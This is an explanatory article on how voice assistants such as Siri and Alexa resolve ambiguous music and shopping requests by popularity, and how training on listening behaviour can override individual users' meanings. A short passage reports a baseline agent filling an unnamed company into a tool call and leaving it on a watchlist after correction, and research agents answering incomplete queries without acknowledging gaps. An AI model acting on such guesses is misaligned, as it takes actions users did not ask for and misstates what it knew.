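# How personal assistants resolve ambiguous requests by popularity, and when this overrides what a user meant

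## What an assistant decides when a request is ambiguous

Personal assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa respond to requests in everyday language to play music, call contacts or add groceries to a shopping cart. These requests tend to be very short. In *Noise Robust Named Entity Understanding for Voice Assistants*, Muralidharan, Moniz and colleagues at Apple (2020) report an average of five tokens, roughly five words, and note that this leaves little context for telling one meaning from another. A short request often has several possible meanings, and the assistant has to choose one before it can act.

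Muralidharan, Kao and colleagues (2019) give the example "Play one by Metallica" in *Leveraging User Engagement Signals For Entity Labeling in a Virtual Assistant*. The speaker may want "One", a single the American heavy metal band released in 1989, or may want any song by the band. Playing "One" satisfies both requests, so a listener who wanted any song may not notice a misreading at first. It becomes a problem if the assistant plays the same seven-minute track every time.

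### From the spoken words to the song

The assistant handles the request in stages. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, sometimes with errors, as in Apple's example "Play Bohemian raspberry". A classifier sorts the text into a domain such as music, sports or weather. A language-understanding component then identifies the action ("play") and the words that refer to an entity, such as a particular song, artist or contact. It gives those words an entity label for the type of thing they refer to. Entity resolution links the labelled words to one item in a catalogue or contact list, and a last component acts on it.

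"Play one by Metallica" could be a request for the song "One" or for any Metallica song. A capital letter could distinguish the two in writing, but they sound the same in speech, so the assistant has to choose between them when it labels the words. In the scheme that Muralidharan and colleagues used in 2019, "Metallica" gets the label for a music artist under either reading. The word "one" gets either the label for a song title or a default label for words that don't refer to an entity. If "one" is labelled as a title, the assistant searches for Metallica's song "One" and finds it. Otherwise, the artist is the only constraint, and any track by the band satisfies the request.

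According to Amazon's *Alexa Music, Radio, and Podcast Skill API Components Reference*, Alexa describes what the user wants to a music company as a list of typed attributes. A particular song is an attribute of type TRACK with an identifier from the company's catalogue. A request for any song by an artist has an ARTIST attribute and a media type of TRACK, with no song identifier, so the two readings of the Metallica request produce different messages. A play request also contains filters and some context, including an identifier for the user, but Amazon's *Alexa.Media.Search Interface* lists no field for the words the user spoke. A music company that receives the identifier for "One" therefore cannot tell whether the user said something less specific. It could look up the user's listening history, but Alexa has already specified which song to find.

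The Apple design of 2020 waits longer before committing to a label. It keeps up to five alternative labellings of a request and searches the catalogue separately for each. Each search returns at most 25 candidates, and the system keeps only those of the type that the labelling calls for. A neural network then scores each labelling together with its candidates, and the system picks the highest-scoring combination. The system can therefore keep the any-song reading of "one" past the labelling stage and choose it later.

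It has to outweigh popularity, though, which enters the calculation twice. Muralidharan and colleagues define an entity's popularity as its prior usage probability, or how often past requests have involved it. The catalogue search adds popularity to a score for how well the words match, and the neural network then takes popularity as one of its inputs. Another input records whether the entities in a labelling are related, as a song is to the artist who recorded it. The song reading of the Metallica request contains such a pair, but the any-song reading contains only the band. The network's training determines how much weight each input gets, but neither popularity nor relatedness obviously helps the listener who wanted any song.

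An assistant can sometimes use a music catalogue to rule out a reading. Muralidharan and colleagues added such a check to the 2019 system. When a labelling pairs a title with an artist, the assistant looks up the pair in a music database and demotes the labelling if no such song exists. For "Play something by Taylor Swift", the database has no Taylor Swift song called "Something", so the request must be for any of her songs. The Beatles did record a song called "Something", so for "Play something by the Beatles" the check supports the title label. Where the check applied, it cut labelling errors roughly in half. But it tests only whether a song exists. Metallica's "One" exists, so the check accepts the song reading whether or not the speaker meant that song. Likewise, it supports the title label for "Something" even when a Beatles fan would have been happy with any of the band's songs.

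### Where the ambiguity lies

With "one", it is unclear what type of thing the word refers to, if it refers to anything. In other requests, the type is clear but the item is not. Pearl Jam, Moby, the Chemical Brothers and Blackpink have all released songs called "Go". If a user says "play the song Go", the title label is certainly correct, but the assistant still has to choose among the recordings. VentureBeat's *Amazon AI predicts users' musical tastes based on playback duration* (2018) gives the example of "Hello", which is the title of songs by both Lionel Richie and Adele. Labelling can't settle which song the user meant, so the assistant has to choose during entity resolution.

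Popularity is an obvious way to choose between possible matches, and music catalogues already include popularity figures. Amazon's *Music Catalog Reference* requires a popularity value between 0 and 100 for every track, album and artist that a company lists with Alexa. The company may add separate values for particular countries and languages, but there is no field for individual listeners. In Amazon's sample catalogue, the Soundgarden album *Louder Than Love* has a popularity of 50 by default and 75 for English speakers in the United States. The reference does not explain what Alexa does with these figures, so they show what information is available at this stage, but not how Alexa ranks songs.

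Other requests are clearly worded but underspecified, meaning they leave out something the assistant needs in order to act. *Personalized Entity Resolution with Dynamic Heterogeneous Knowledge Graph Representations* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Amazon's Alexa group, discusses the request "add milk to my cart". Shops sell milk as specific products with names like "Horizon Organic Shelf-Stable 1% Lowfat Milk", which customers rarely use when they speak. One customer may want a certain organic milk, and another may want the carton they buy every week.

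*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) argues that the details people leave out of requests are not random, because people tend to skip what seems obvious to them. Someone who has bought the same milk for years has no reason to name it. But what is obvious differs between households, so the same request, "add milk to my cart," can mean a different milk in each.

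Researchers define "ambiguous" differently. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reserves the term for requests where the user's intent is uncertain, and uses "underspecified" for requests where the intent is clear but some fact about the case is missing. By that definition, the milk request is a mixed case, since the missing fact is the customer's own preference. The paper also suggests that ambiguity is easier to detect than underspecification, because the competing meanings are present in the request, while nothing in the request marks a missing detail. That seems right for a careful human reader, but it is less clear for a component that outputs only its best labelling, since that output omits the competing meaning of "one" just as it omits the brand of milk.

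Music requests are useful to study, partly because they are so common. Rosie Jones of Spotify, in a talk summarised in *Conversational Search* (2020), cited a finding that about a quarter of all queries to assistants such as Google Home and Alexa are searches for music. She described requests of varying vagueness, from an unclear name to a genre alone to "play something I like". Popularity can't usefully resolve that last request, which explicitly depends on who is speaking. The request "play one by Metallica" also depends on the speaker, but its wording doesn't show it.

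### Why voice raises the stakes

Search engines can usually handle an ambiguous query by showing results for several readings of it on a page of ten links, where a user who meant the less common one can scroll down. A voice assistant can present far fewer options, and it would be impractical for it to read out ten Metallica songs and wait for a choice. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) reports that simply converting text results into audio makes for a worse experience and demands more mental effort from the listener. It also cites work suggesting that people may favour the results they hear first and last.

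An assistant usually commits to a single answer. Lin and colleagues reasoned that a voice assistant returns one result, so they counted a shopping request as correctly resolved only if the product the customer went on to buy was ranked first. Alexa's music interface also distinguishes between speech and screens. When a user says "play", the music company returns one piece of content, which can be a track or something broader, such as a playlist. When a user says "show me songs by Adele" on a device with a display, Amazon uses a different kind of request, which returns a list.

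Preferring the more popular reading pushes the less common one down the list on a results page, but in a spoken exchange the less common reading never appears. The user then learns that the assistant had alternatives only by rejecting what it did and trying again.

The assistant could ask what the user meant, but answering takes time, and many people would rather hear the wrong song than answer a question. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for evaluating voice agents, calls for an agent to clear up ambiguity especially before it changes a record or does something irreversible, and does not require a question before a simple lookup. A song is easy to stop, so the assistant carries out most music requests without asking.

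### The same choice in assistants built on language models

An assistant that runs on a large language model may have no separate labelling stage. Instead, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured command with named arguments that another program executes. If the music tool has an argument for the song title, the model still has to decide whether to write "One" there or leave it empty, and that choice determines what plays, just as the label did.

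Models sometimes fill in a tool argument that they should have left empty. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist without naming the company. The baseline model supplied Apple, looked up the ticker symbol and added the stock. When the user then specified Zeta Corp, the model added that too but left Apple on the list. An agent trained with the paper's method asked for the company's name before acting. One case cannot show why the baseline model chose Apple over an obscure company, but it does show that a guess in a tool call can have effects that remain after the user corrects it, which rarely happens when an assistant plays the wrong song.

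Language models also do not reliably detect when they are guessing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested deep research agents, which search for sources and write up an answer, on queries with key information missing. The agents could answer without acknowledging the gap, state an assumption and continue, or ask the user. Every agent most often answered without acknowledging the gap, and even agents that detected one usually made an assumption instead of asking. The paper suggests that the unacknowledged gaps may be mild ones, where a plausible interpretation is easy to infer. That may well be true, but "plausible" here means plausible for a typical user, and the person asking may not be typical.

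### The footnote of 2019

In the Apple paper on listening behaviour, Muralidharan and colleagues describe mostly successes. Their system learned labels partly from what users did after a request, such as whether they kept listening to the song. They report that most people who say "Play one by Metallica" listen to the song "One", so a model trained on this behaviour learns to treat "one" as a title. The song is the majority reading, which is what users mean in most requests with the same wording. The researchers present this as a benefit because the model picks up the preferences of the user population.

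A footnote to the same sentence notes that there may be cases where "an individual user's preference is overwritten by the population ...", such as when a user actually wants any song by Metallica. An override occurs when the assistant acts on the majority reading although this user meant another. The footnote suggests that future work could address the problem by using individual users' own behaviour.

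The paper does not estimate how often overrides happen, and its main test of user-facing results could not have revealed them. The researchers ran about 5,000 past music requests through the old and new versions of the system, and annotators graded each response as satisfactory or not. The people who made the requests never heard these responses. An annotator who sees "Play one by Metallica" followed by the song "One" has good reason to mark it satisfactory, whichever reading the speaker meant.

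## How listening behaviour becomes training labels

A labelling model needs many correctly labelled requests to learn which words name a song and which name an artist. People can label requests by hand, but the work is slow and, for music, takes knowledge that many annotators lack. Muralidharan and colleagues give the example "Play the the kingdom of rain". "Kingdom of Rain" is a song by the post-punk band The The, but an annotator who has never heard of the band could easily think the speaker repeated "the" by accident.

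In the Apple method, which Muralidharan and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2018, human annotators supply only coarse labels. They mark "the the kingdom of rain" as a music entity of some kind, without deciding where the artist's name ends and the title begins. The fine labels, which separate titles, artists and albums, come from what users did after making a request. If a user then listened to a particular song, a program can look up its title and artist and search for both in the user's words, so annotators don't need to recognise the band The The. Labels are also easier to collect this way. The researchers used up to 520,000 requests labelled from behaviour, but at most 120,000 labelled by humans.

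### What counts as success

An engagement signal is behaviour that researchers treat as a sign of success or failure, without asking the user. For music, Muralidharan and colleagues counted a request as successful if the user listened to the song for more than 30 seconds. They counted it as a failure if the user stopped the song and switched to another, or if the assistant said it couldn't find the song and the user then found it by hand. They found that most switches to a related song followed a mistake by the assistant, though users sometimes change their minds about a song it chose correctly.

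The researchers set the 30-second threshold by comparing how long songs had played with annotators' grades of whether the requests had succeeded. The annotators approved of the vast majority of songs that had played for over 30 seconds. The paper does not report how many successful requests ended sooner, or how the users themselves would have graded them. Thirty seconds of listening is therefore a proxy for an annotator's opinion that the song fitted the words of the request.

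*Considering Durations and Replays to Improve Music Recommender Systems* (2017) already used the same 30-second cut-off, treating any shorter play as a skip. It counted a track as liked only if it had at least two plays of over 30 seconds and no skips.

Rao, Ture and colleagues (2017), in *Talking to Your TV*, had already used behaviour to label voice requests, in their case spoken requests to Comcast's television boxes. If a viewer started a programme within 30 seconds of the last request and watched it for at least 150 seconds, that programme became the label for the whole series of requests. A week of use in February 2016 yielded 13 million labelled series of requests. The researchers chose the two limits as a compromise, since stricter limits give more reliable labels but fewer of them. Such labels can distinguish between viewers who use the same words to mean different things. For example,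 "Chicago Fire" is both a television drama and a soccer team, and what the viewer watches next is good evidence of which one they meant.

Negative signals are harder to interpret. *Why People Skip Music?* (2023) points out that people may skip a song they like because they recently heard it somewhere else. A Metallica fan might well skip "One" the third time it plays in a week. Developers of voice assistants also commonly treat an interruption as a sign of displeasure. *What Do You Mean I'm Funny?* (2019), a study of an assistant's joke feature, instead tried measuring whether the user asked for another joke within five minutes and whether they came back the next day. The researchers described both measures as noisy.

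Some teams combine several clues. *A Transformer-Based User Satisfaction Prediction for Proactive Interaction Mechanism in DuerOS* (2022) describes how experts labelled a few exchanges with the Chinese assistant DuerOS, and a simple statistical model then estimated satisfaction in the rest. The model used clues such as how long the user waited before speaking again and whether the next request contained words of complaint.

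### From the song back to the words

Muralidharan and colleagues use the request "Play play that song train" to explain their method. The words could refer to a song called "Train" by an artist called Play That Song, but the user wants "Play That Song" by the band Train.

In the request "play play that song train", the coarse model marks everything after the first "play" as a single music entity, and the assistant searches for that whole phrase. If it finds the right song and the user listens for more than 30 seconds, a program retrieves the song's title, album and artist and compares them with the request. It labels "play that song" as the title and "train" as the artist, and gives the first "play" the default label. This creates a finely labelled training example without human annotation.

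The comparison has to allow for errors, because speech recognition often misspells names that the catalogue spells correctly. The program uses a fuzzy match based on edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one piece of text into another. "Your beautiful" becomes "you're beautiful" with two insertions, an apostrophe and an "e". The paper doesn't give its scoring formula, but one common choice is to divide the number of changes by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from one. This example has two changes and a longer text of 16 characters, so it would score about 0.88. The program accepts matches that score above 0.8, a threshold the researchers chose because people tended to rate such pairs as highly similar.

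If the assistant plays the wrong thing and the user corrects it, the program labels the original request with the title and artist of the song the user finally chose. It does the same if the user rewords the request and then gets the right song. Amazon later used such rewording as a signal on a larger scale. A failed request that the user doesn't correct produces no fine-grained labels. *Federated Self-Learning with Weak Supervision for Speech Recognition* (2023) proposes using corrections similarly to improve speech transcription, although its experiments used machine-generated substitutes for real user behaviour.

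### Which label "one" receives

For "Play that song", the method works because only one reading makes sense once the song is known. "Play one by Metallica" is different because the user could sensibly mean either the song "One" or any song by Metallica. Muralidharan and colleagues do not work through the possible outcomes, but the outcomes in this table follow from the rules. "Enter Sandman" stands for any other Metallica song.

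| The assistant plays | The user | Label for "one" |
|---|---|---|
| "One" | listens for over 30 seconds | song title |
| "One" | stops it and picks "Enter Sandman" | default |
| "Enter Sandman" | listens for over 30 seconds | default |
| "Enter Sandman" | stops it and picks "One" | song title |

In the top row, listeners who asked for "One" produce the same title label as listeners who wanted any Metallica song and were happy enough with this one.

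Suppose 60 of every 100 users who make the request want "One" and 40 want any song. If the assistant plays "One" for everyone and nobody stops it, the method produces 100 title labels, including 40 for users who wanted any song. If the assistant plays other songs, and the 60 stop them and pick "One", the method produces 60 title labels and 40 any-song labels. The labels can therefore show this split only if the assistant sometimes plays something other than "One".

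This weakens the paper's claim that most users who make the request listen to "One". The paper gives no count, and a count would show what those users meant only if it separated the people who wanted the song from those who simply let it play. Most users may well mean the song, since the band has a famous track with that name, but the listening figures would look much the same if they didn't.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, found a severe case of the same problem. He retrained small language models every night on the attempts that a separate model had judged successful from the user's reaction alone. In one set of customer-service tasks, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not whether the assistant had done the job. About 80% of the attempts the assistant learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked it. The separate model had interpreted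 the thanks correctly, but the customers didn't know that anything was wrong. A person who wants any Metallica song and hears "One" is in a similar position, because nothing in the music shows that the assistant took "one" for a title.

Labels based on what a system played can contradict the request. Suresh (2026), in *When the Label Ignores the Request*, examined simulated music conversations in which the label for each turn is the track that the simulated recommender chose. In 41 of the 82 turns where the listener asked for a song by name, the label was a different track. One listener asked for Parliament's "Mothership Connection (Star Child)", and the label was "Intimate Connection" by Kleeer. The recommender could only choose from a small pool of tracks, so it had to pick another if the requested song wasn't there. Suresh added the requested song as a further correct answer in 1.5% of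 the training turns. A model trained this way ranked the requested song first in 66 of the 82 turns, compared with 46 for a model trained on the original labels alone.

Apple's method avoids this error because it labels words as a title only if they resemble the song's title. But it is prone to the opposite error of finding a title where the user didn't mean one. Suresh's remedy can't help there, since it relies on the user having clearly named a song.

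### Training on two kinds of label

The human labels and the behaviour labels belong to different schemes, and a request may have only one kind, so Muralidharan and colleagues trained a single neural network to predict both. The network receives each word as a list of numbers, along with information about the domain and context. Two bidirectional LSTM layers process the request from left to right and from right to left, so that the representation of each word depends on the words on both sides. One output layer uses this representation to give each word a probability for every coarse label, and a separate output layer does the same for the fine labels.

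During training, the program repeatedly draws a small batch of requests from one of the two sources and adjusts the network to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the labels:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P_k + \lambda R$$

Here *n* is the number of words in the batch, and *P* with the subscript *k* is the probability that the network gave to the correct label of word *k*. In a batch from the human annotators, the correct labels are the coarse ones and the probabilities come from the coarse output layer. In a batch labelled from behaviour, both are fine. *R* is the sum of the squares of the network's weights, and λ sets how much it counts. This last term penalises large weights, which discourages the network from memorising its examples. (The paper puts both kinds of batch into one formula and prints it without minus signs, but its description of the training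 requires them.)

If the label for "train" is artist, the word adds about 0.11 to the loss when the network gave that label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gave a probability of 0.1. The loss treats a label from behaviour as correct, whatever the user's reason for listening, and the formula does not depend on who made the request.

Each batch updates the output layer for its own kind of label and the shared layers beneath it, so training on fine labels can improve coarse labelling. Drawing batches from both sources equally often gave the best results. Because there were 5,000 human-labelled requests and 520,000 behaviour-labelled ones, each human-labelled request was used about a hundred times as often as each behaviour-labelled one.

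### The check against a music database

A further step distinguishes "something by the Beatles" from "something by Taylor Swift". A program takes the network's five most probable labellings of a request. For each one with at least two related entities, such as a title and an artist, it searches a music database for a matching song. A ranking module with hand-written rules then uses the results to choose the final labelling. The Beatles have a song called "Something", so the module favours labelling the word as a title. Taylor Swift has no song by that name, so the module ranks the title labelling lower and can choose the reading "any song by Taylor Swift" instead.

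However, only the song reading can pass the check, because a labelling needs at least two entities to pass and the any-song reading contains only the artist. The any-song reading can still benefit if the song reading fails.

### What the labels improved

Muralidharan and colleagues tested the network on requests that annotators had labelled by hand, and counted a request as an error if any of its labels was wrong. With 5,000 human-labelled requests for training, the error rate for coarse labels was 10.71%. It fell to 9.58% when they added 260,000 requests with labels from behaviour. With 120,000 human-labelled requests, the same addition lowered the rate only from 7.63% to 7.46%. Doubling the number of behaviour-labelled requests to 520,000 did not consistently reduce errors further on this task.

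The behaviour labels were most useful when human labels were scarce, as they are for a team launching a new feature. Adding 260,000 behaviour labels to 5,000 human-labelled requests helped more than adding another 5,000 human-labelled requests. Even with 90,000 human-labelled requests, adding the behaviour labels helped slightly more than another 30,000 human-labelled requests would have.

Fine labels were harder to predict. Before the database check, the network got at least one fine label wrong in 17% to 18% of requests, and adding coarse labels from people hardly changed this error rate. Doubling the behaviour labels lowered it by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points. The researchers could not compare these figures with the original system, which produced only coarse labels, and they did not train a version on fine labels written by people. The experiment shows that a network can learn fine labels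 from behaviour, but not whether it learns them better or worse than from a knowledgeable annotator's labels.

The database check applied to about 16% of the test requests. For these, it lowered the fine error rate from 5.5–6.9% to 3.0–3.4%. Across all requests, the error rate fell by less than one percentage point, because the check covered few requests and those were easier than average. The figures imply an error rate of around 20% on the rest.

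In the final test, on about 5,000 past requests, the share of responses that annotators graded unsatisfactory fell by 24.64% relative to the old system. The paper doesn't give the underlying rates, so the drop could be from 40% to about 30% or from 4% to about 3%. The new system differed from the old one in its fine labels, behaviour data and database check, and the test can't separate their effects. The new system seems to have handled awkward wording better. The paper mentions "Can you play Malibu from Miley Cyrus new album" as a request the system got right.

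### Who judged the results

An annotator can reliably judge the Miley Cyrus request because its words name the song, but not "Play one by Metallica", which names only the artist. The study relied on annotators at every stage, including to grade the plays used to set the 30-second threshold and to label the test requests. None of these stages could therefore reveal when popularity overrode what a user meant.

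The choice of requests for the final test may also have concealed cases where the assistant overrode what the user meant. The researchers selected requests that refer to more than one entity. "Play one by Metallica" refers to two entities if the user wants the song "One", but only to the band if the user wants any Metallica song. A strict selection would therefore have left out users who wanted any Metallica song and got "One".

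In later studies, outsiders often misjudged what users thought of a response. For *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked three people with years of call-centre experience to judge 50 responses each from a Chinese AI assistant, half of which had received positive feedback and half negative. Their verdicts matched the feedback in 68%, 74% and 66% of cases, where guessing would give about 50%. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) also reports considerable differences between users' and outsiders' ratings in quite a few conversations, partly because people disagree about how long a response should be. These figures can't be applied to Apple's test, because judging a long chat response is harder than judging whether the right song played, but they are still a reason not to assume that an annotator's approval means the user was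 satisfied.

Some of the disagreement seems to depend on who the user is. Hong and colleagues also asked five language models to predict the users' feedback. Telling the models to reason step by step or showing them examples did not consistently improve accuracy, but accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points on average when they were told to first infer what kind of person the user was.

Another option is to test with live users, as Park, Li and colleagues (2020) did for Alexa in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*. They trained part of the assistant on signs of dissatisfaction and on users' second attempts at a request, then had annotators compare the old and new systems on 2,000 requests that the two had interpreted differently. The annotators judged the new interpretation better in 367 cases and worse in 196, and most of the others were ties. In the live test that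 followed, the share of differently interpreted requests that showed signs of dissatisfaction fell from 72.9% to 42.2%.

This is stronger evidence than Apple's, because the people who made the requests heard the responses. But an automatic detector labelled users as dissatisfied based on behaviour such as stopping or interrupting the assistant. Someone who wanted any Metallica song and tolerated "One" would count as satisfied.

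Among the 196 losses, Park and colleagues describe one that looks like an override. A user who was trying out free content of one media type said "Play Wings of Fire". The old system looked for the title in that media type, but the new system switched to another. The researchers suspect that the new system had learned from other users' similar requests to favour the more dominant type. They suggest using personal signals in future, and asking the user a question when a request is truly ambiguous.

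### Labels from behaviour in the age of chatbots

Chatbots have made labels inferred from behaviour attractive again, since few users press the feedback buttons. In 40,000 sessions, Hong and colleagues found 65 explicit dislikes, but 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. However, chatbots have no equivalent of a song playing for 30 seconds. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that behaviour while reading a chatbot's answers varies greatly between people and depends strongly on the length of the answer. A single threshold for everyone would therefore be hard to justify. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) adds that silence is ambiguous, since a satisfied user may not copy the answer. Music services have the opposite problem, because they count a listener who does nothing as satisfied.

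Complaints contain more information than silence, but training on them doesn't reliably help. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) took responses that users had complained about and had a stronger model write new ones, either with or without seeing the complaint. They then trained two smaller models on the results. Using the complaints gave higher scores in three of four comparisons on a set of short questions, but lower scores in all four on longer, more detailed questions. One explanation they offer is that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. They also note that people want different things, and leave open whose preferences a model should follow.

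More recent work ties labels to individual users. *Vela* (2026) used records from 100,000 users of a social media platform. It divided stretches of each user's history in two, gave a language model the earlier part, and checked many of the model's answers against what the same person did later. The same question can then have different correct answers for different people, which Apple's labels did not allow for. Training raised the model's score on tasks of this kind from 51.5 to 63.0, but only from 43.8 to 44.0 on a separate test of predicting which products a person would buy.

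## Why a model trained on everyone picks one reading

The Apple network learns from the behaviour of many people, and Muralidharan and colleagues don't mention the user's identity among its inputs. This is pooled training, in which one model learns from everyone without information about who made each request. If people mean different things by the same words, such a model can learn only how common each meaning is.

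### From shares to a single label

Let *x* be the wording "Play one by Metallica" and *y* a possible label for "one". Across all requests with this wording, the share with label *y* is a weighted average over users:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{u} p(u \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, u)$$

Here *p(u | x)* is the share of these requests that come from user *u*, and *p(y | x, u)* is how often that user means *y* by these words. A model that never receives *u* can learn the average on the left, but not the separate terms on the right.

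Training pushes the model towards that average. The Apple network minimises cross-entropy, which is the loss described earlier without its penalty on large weights. Suppose a share *s* of the labels for "one" are title labels, and the network gives the title a probability of *a*. The average loss for this word is then

$$L(a) = -s \log a - (1-s)\log(1-a)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives *a* = *s*. If 80% of the labels are title labels, the loss is lowest, at about 0.50, when the network gives the title a probability of 0.8. The loss rises to 0.69 if that probability is 0.5, and to 0.93 if it is 0.99. A real network only comes close to the best probability, because it uses the same weights for many other requests.

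At this point the model still gives the minority reading a probability of 0.2. The system then has to act, and it discards that reading by choosing the most likely label. Everyone who says these words in the same context gives the model the same input, so everyone gets the song. If 80% of the requests come from people who always mean the song and 20% from people who always mean any song, the error rate is 20% overall, but zero for the larger group and 100% for the smaller one.

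Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call this pattern, in which a low average error hides a high error for a small group, representation disparity. They consider a population of several groups, where the developer knows neither the groups' sizes nor who belongs to which. One of their examples is a speech recogniser that works well overall but badly for minority accents. A better recogniser could reduce those errors, since accents sound different and a model can learn more than one. But two people who say "Play one by Metallica" may sound alike in every relevant way. If they do, a larger network or more data of the same kind won't help the model distinguish them.

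The 80/20 split could also arise if every user wants the song four times out of five and any song the fifth time. The assistant would then misread everyone equally often, and knowing who is speaking would not help. The pooled figure is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Apple's footnote about individual preferences matters only to the extent that people differ from one another.

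In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) show how a classifier can turn a majority in its data into a single label for everyone. Their example is a set of photographs of female healthcare workers who could be either doctors or nurses. If the dataset has twice as many nurses as doctors and the pictures offer no other clue, the classifier with the fewest expected errors labels every woman a nurse. In their experiment with real photographs, which do offer other clues, the model exaggerated the majority less, but the effect was still large. For activities where most people in the training pictures were women, about 70% on average, the trained model labelled 90% of the people as female.

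### Counting requests instead of people

The weights *p(u | x)* in the formula are shares of requests, so people who make a request more often count for more. Suppose ten people say "Play one by Metallica". Three of them make the request 20 times each, always wanting any Metallica song. The other seven make it five times each, always wanting "One". If the labels match what everyone meant, the training data contain 60 any-song labels and 35 title labels. The model learns a probability of about 63% for the any-song reading, and the assistant applies it to everybody, although seven of the ten users meant "One".

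Each heavy user has a weight of 20/95, or about 21%, and each light user about 5%. If the developers weighted every user equally, the title would win with 70%.

Whether to count requests or people depends on which failures a company most wants to avoid. The any-song reading is wrong for 35 of the 95 requests, and the title reading is wrong for 60. A company that wants as few failed requests as possible should count requests. If it cares more about how many customers find that a phrase never works for them, it should count people. The majority reading is determined by counting requests, so in this example only three users in ten want it.

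The Apple paper does not state how the researchers weighted users. It mentions collecting the signals in a way that preserves privacy, but not whether they limited how many requests one person could contribute. They drew their test sets at random from real requests, so unless they corrected for it, heavy users counted for more in the tests too. Such a test would not have shown that a reading was unpopular with most people.

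The weights also change over time, because people who keep getting the wrong result may give up. Hashimoto and colleagues model this in rounds. In each round, a group keeps a fraction of its users that depends on the group's error rate, and some new users join. In their illustration, the fraction that leaves equals the error rate. Suppose that each month 60 new users want "One" and 40 want any Metallica song, and that the assistant always plays "One". In the first month, 60% of users want "One". By the second month, that group has grown to 120, while 40 new users have replaced the 40 disappointed ones who left, so the share is 75%. In the third month, it is 82%.

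People only have to stop using the phrase for this to happen, even if they keep using the assistant. Nobody in this example changed their mind about what the words mean. Few people would give up after a single wrong song, so the real effect is presumably much slower.

### Labels that confirm themselves

Other listeners don't mind "One" and let it play. They stay in the data, but their requests get title labels.

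Let *m* be the share of requests that want "One", and *q* the chance that the assistant plays it. Assume that everyone who wants "One" gets it in the end, either immediately or by switching to it, and so produces a title label. Assume also that everyone else accepts whatever plays. The share of title labels is then

$$m + (1-m)\,q$$

With *m* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.5, the share of title labels is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, although users meant the song in only 40% of the requests. A model trained on these labels picks the title, so the assistant starts to play "One" every time. This raises *q* to 1, so every label in the next round is a title label, and the new data contain no sign that users meant something else in the other 60% of requests.

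The same users can produce either outcome, depending on which reading the assistant starts with. With *m* = 0.4, title labels form a majority only if *q* is greater than one in six. If the assistant plays "One" less often than that for people who want any song, the any-song reading wins and continues to win. But if it answers any-song requests with the band's most popular tracks, "One" may well come up more than one time in six, and the labels will drift back towards the title.

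This is an illustration, and there is no evidence that Siri went through such a cycle. The Apple paper does not describe repeated rounds of training on the behaviour that earlier rounds produced. The assumption that people accept whatever plays is also too strong, since some listeners who wanted any song will stop "One" because they are tired of it. If a share *r* of them do so and pick another track, the share of title labels becomes

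$$m + (1-m)\,q\,(1-r)$$

With *m* = 0.4 and *q* = 1, the title keeps its majority unless more than five-sixths of these listeners object. So the cycle can continue despite many complaints, at least when a sizeable minority wants the song.

Researchers who study recommender systems, which suggest items such as songs or films, call this problem exposure bias. According to *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025), it occurs whenever earlier recommendations affect what users do and therefore what the logs contain. The paper counts a model as resistant if the choice of what to show does not affect the rankings the model learns. The labelling scheme fails this test because *q* appears in the formula. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) adds that such loops make users' behaviour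 more alike, and that the users who got less out of the system were also those whose behaviour became more uniform.

An assistant could break the cycle by occasionally ignoring its preferred reading and playing a different Metallica song at random. If the developers estimate the split from these requests alone, *q* is zero and the formula gives *m*, the correct 40%. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), a theoretical study, also found continuous random exploration to be among the best remedies. However, four in ten users in the experiment have to correct the assistant. If half of those users give up instead, their requests produce no labels, and the estimate falls from 40% to 25%.

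Another remedy is to add labels that don't depend on what the assistant played. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) analysed a generative model that learns from the outputs users select, while users' tastes drift towards what the model produces. They proved that training on selected outputs alone has many possible end points, and that an option with a large enough early lead takes over completely. If developers mix in enough independent data, training reaches the same stable end point wherever it starts, but that end point is only as good as the independent data. In the Metallica case, annotators can't supply this data, so it would have to come from asking the users.

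Users in their setting choose among at least two outputs, while a person who asks a voice assistant for music usually hears one song. The Metallica example also differs because it requires only that listeners tolerate what they hear, not that their tastes change.

Taori and Hashimoto tested how much such loops matter by retraining models round after round on a mixture of human labels and labels from the previous model. With the photographs, the first model already labelled 90% of people as female instead of 70%. After 16 rounds, the figure reached 97% if the models supplied four-fifths of the new labels, and 95% if they supplied half. But in an easier task, where half of the pictures showed dogs, the share labelled as dogs rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds. According to their theory, if the models supply four-fifths of the new labels, the bias can grow to at most five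 times the amount by which a single round of training exaggerates it. If they supply half, it can grow to at most twice that amount. This limit is useful when the first exaggeration is small, but not when the assistant goes from 80% to 100% in a single step.

Some evidence suggests that loops are often harmless. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or cynicism about human nature, then repeatedly trained new models on text their predecessors had written. The traits mostly persisted or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, they grew in only 12 of 270 runs. The traits grew reliably when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers, but mostly did not grow when each cycle restarted from the original model.

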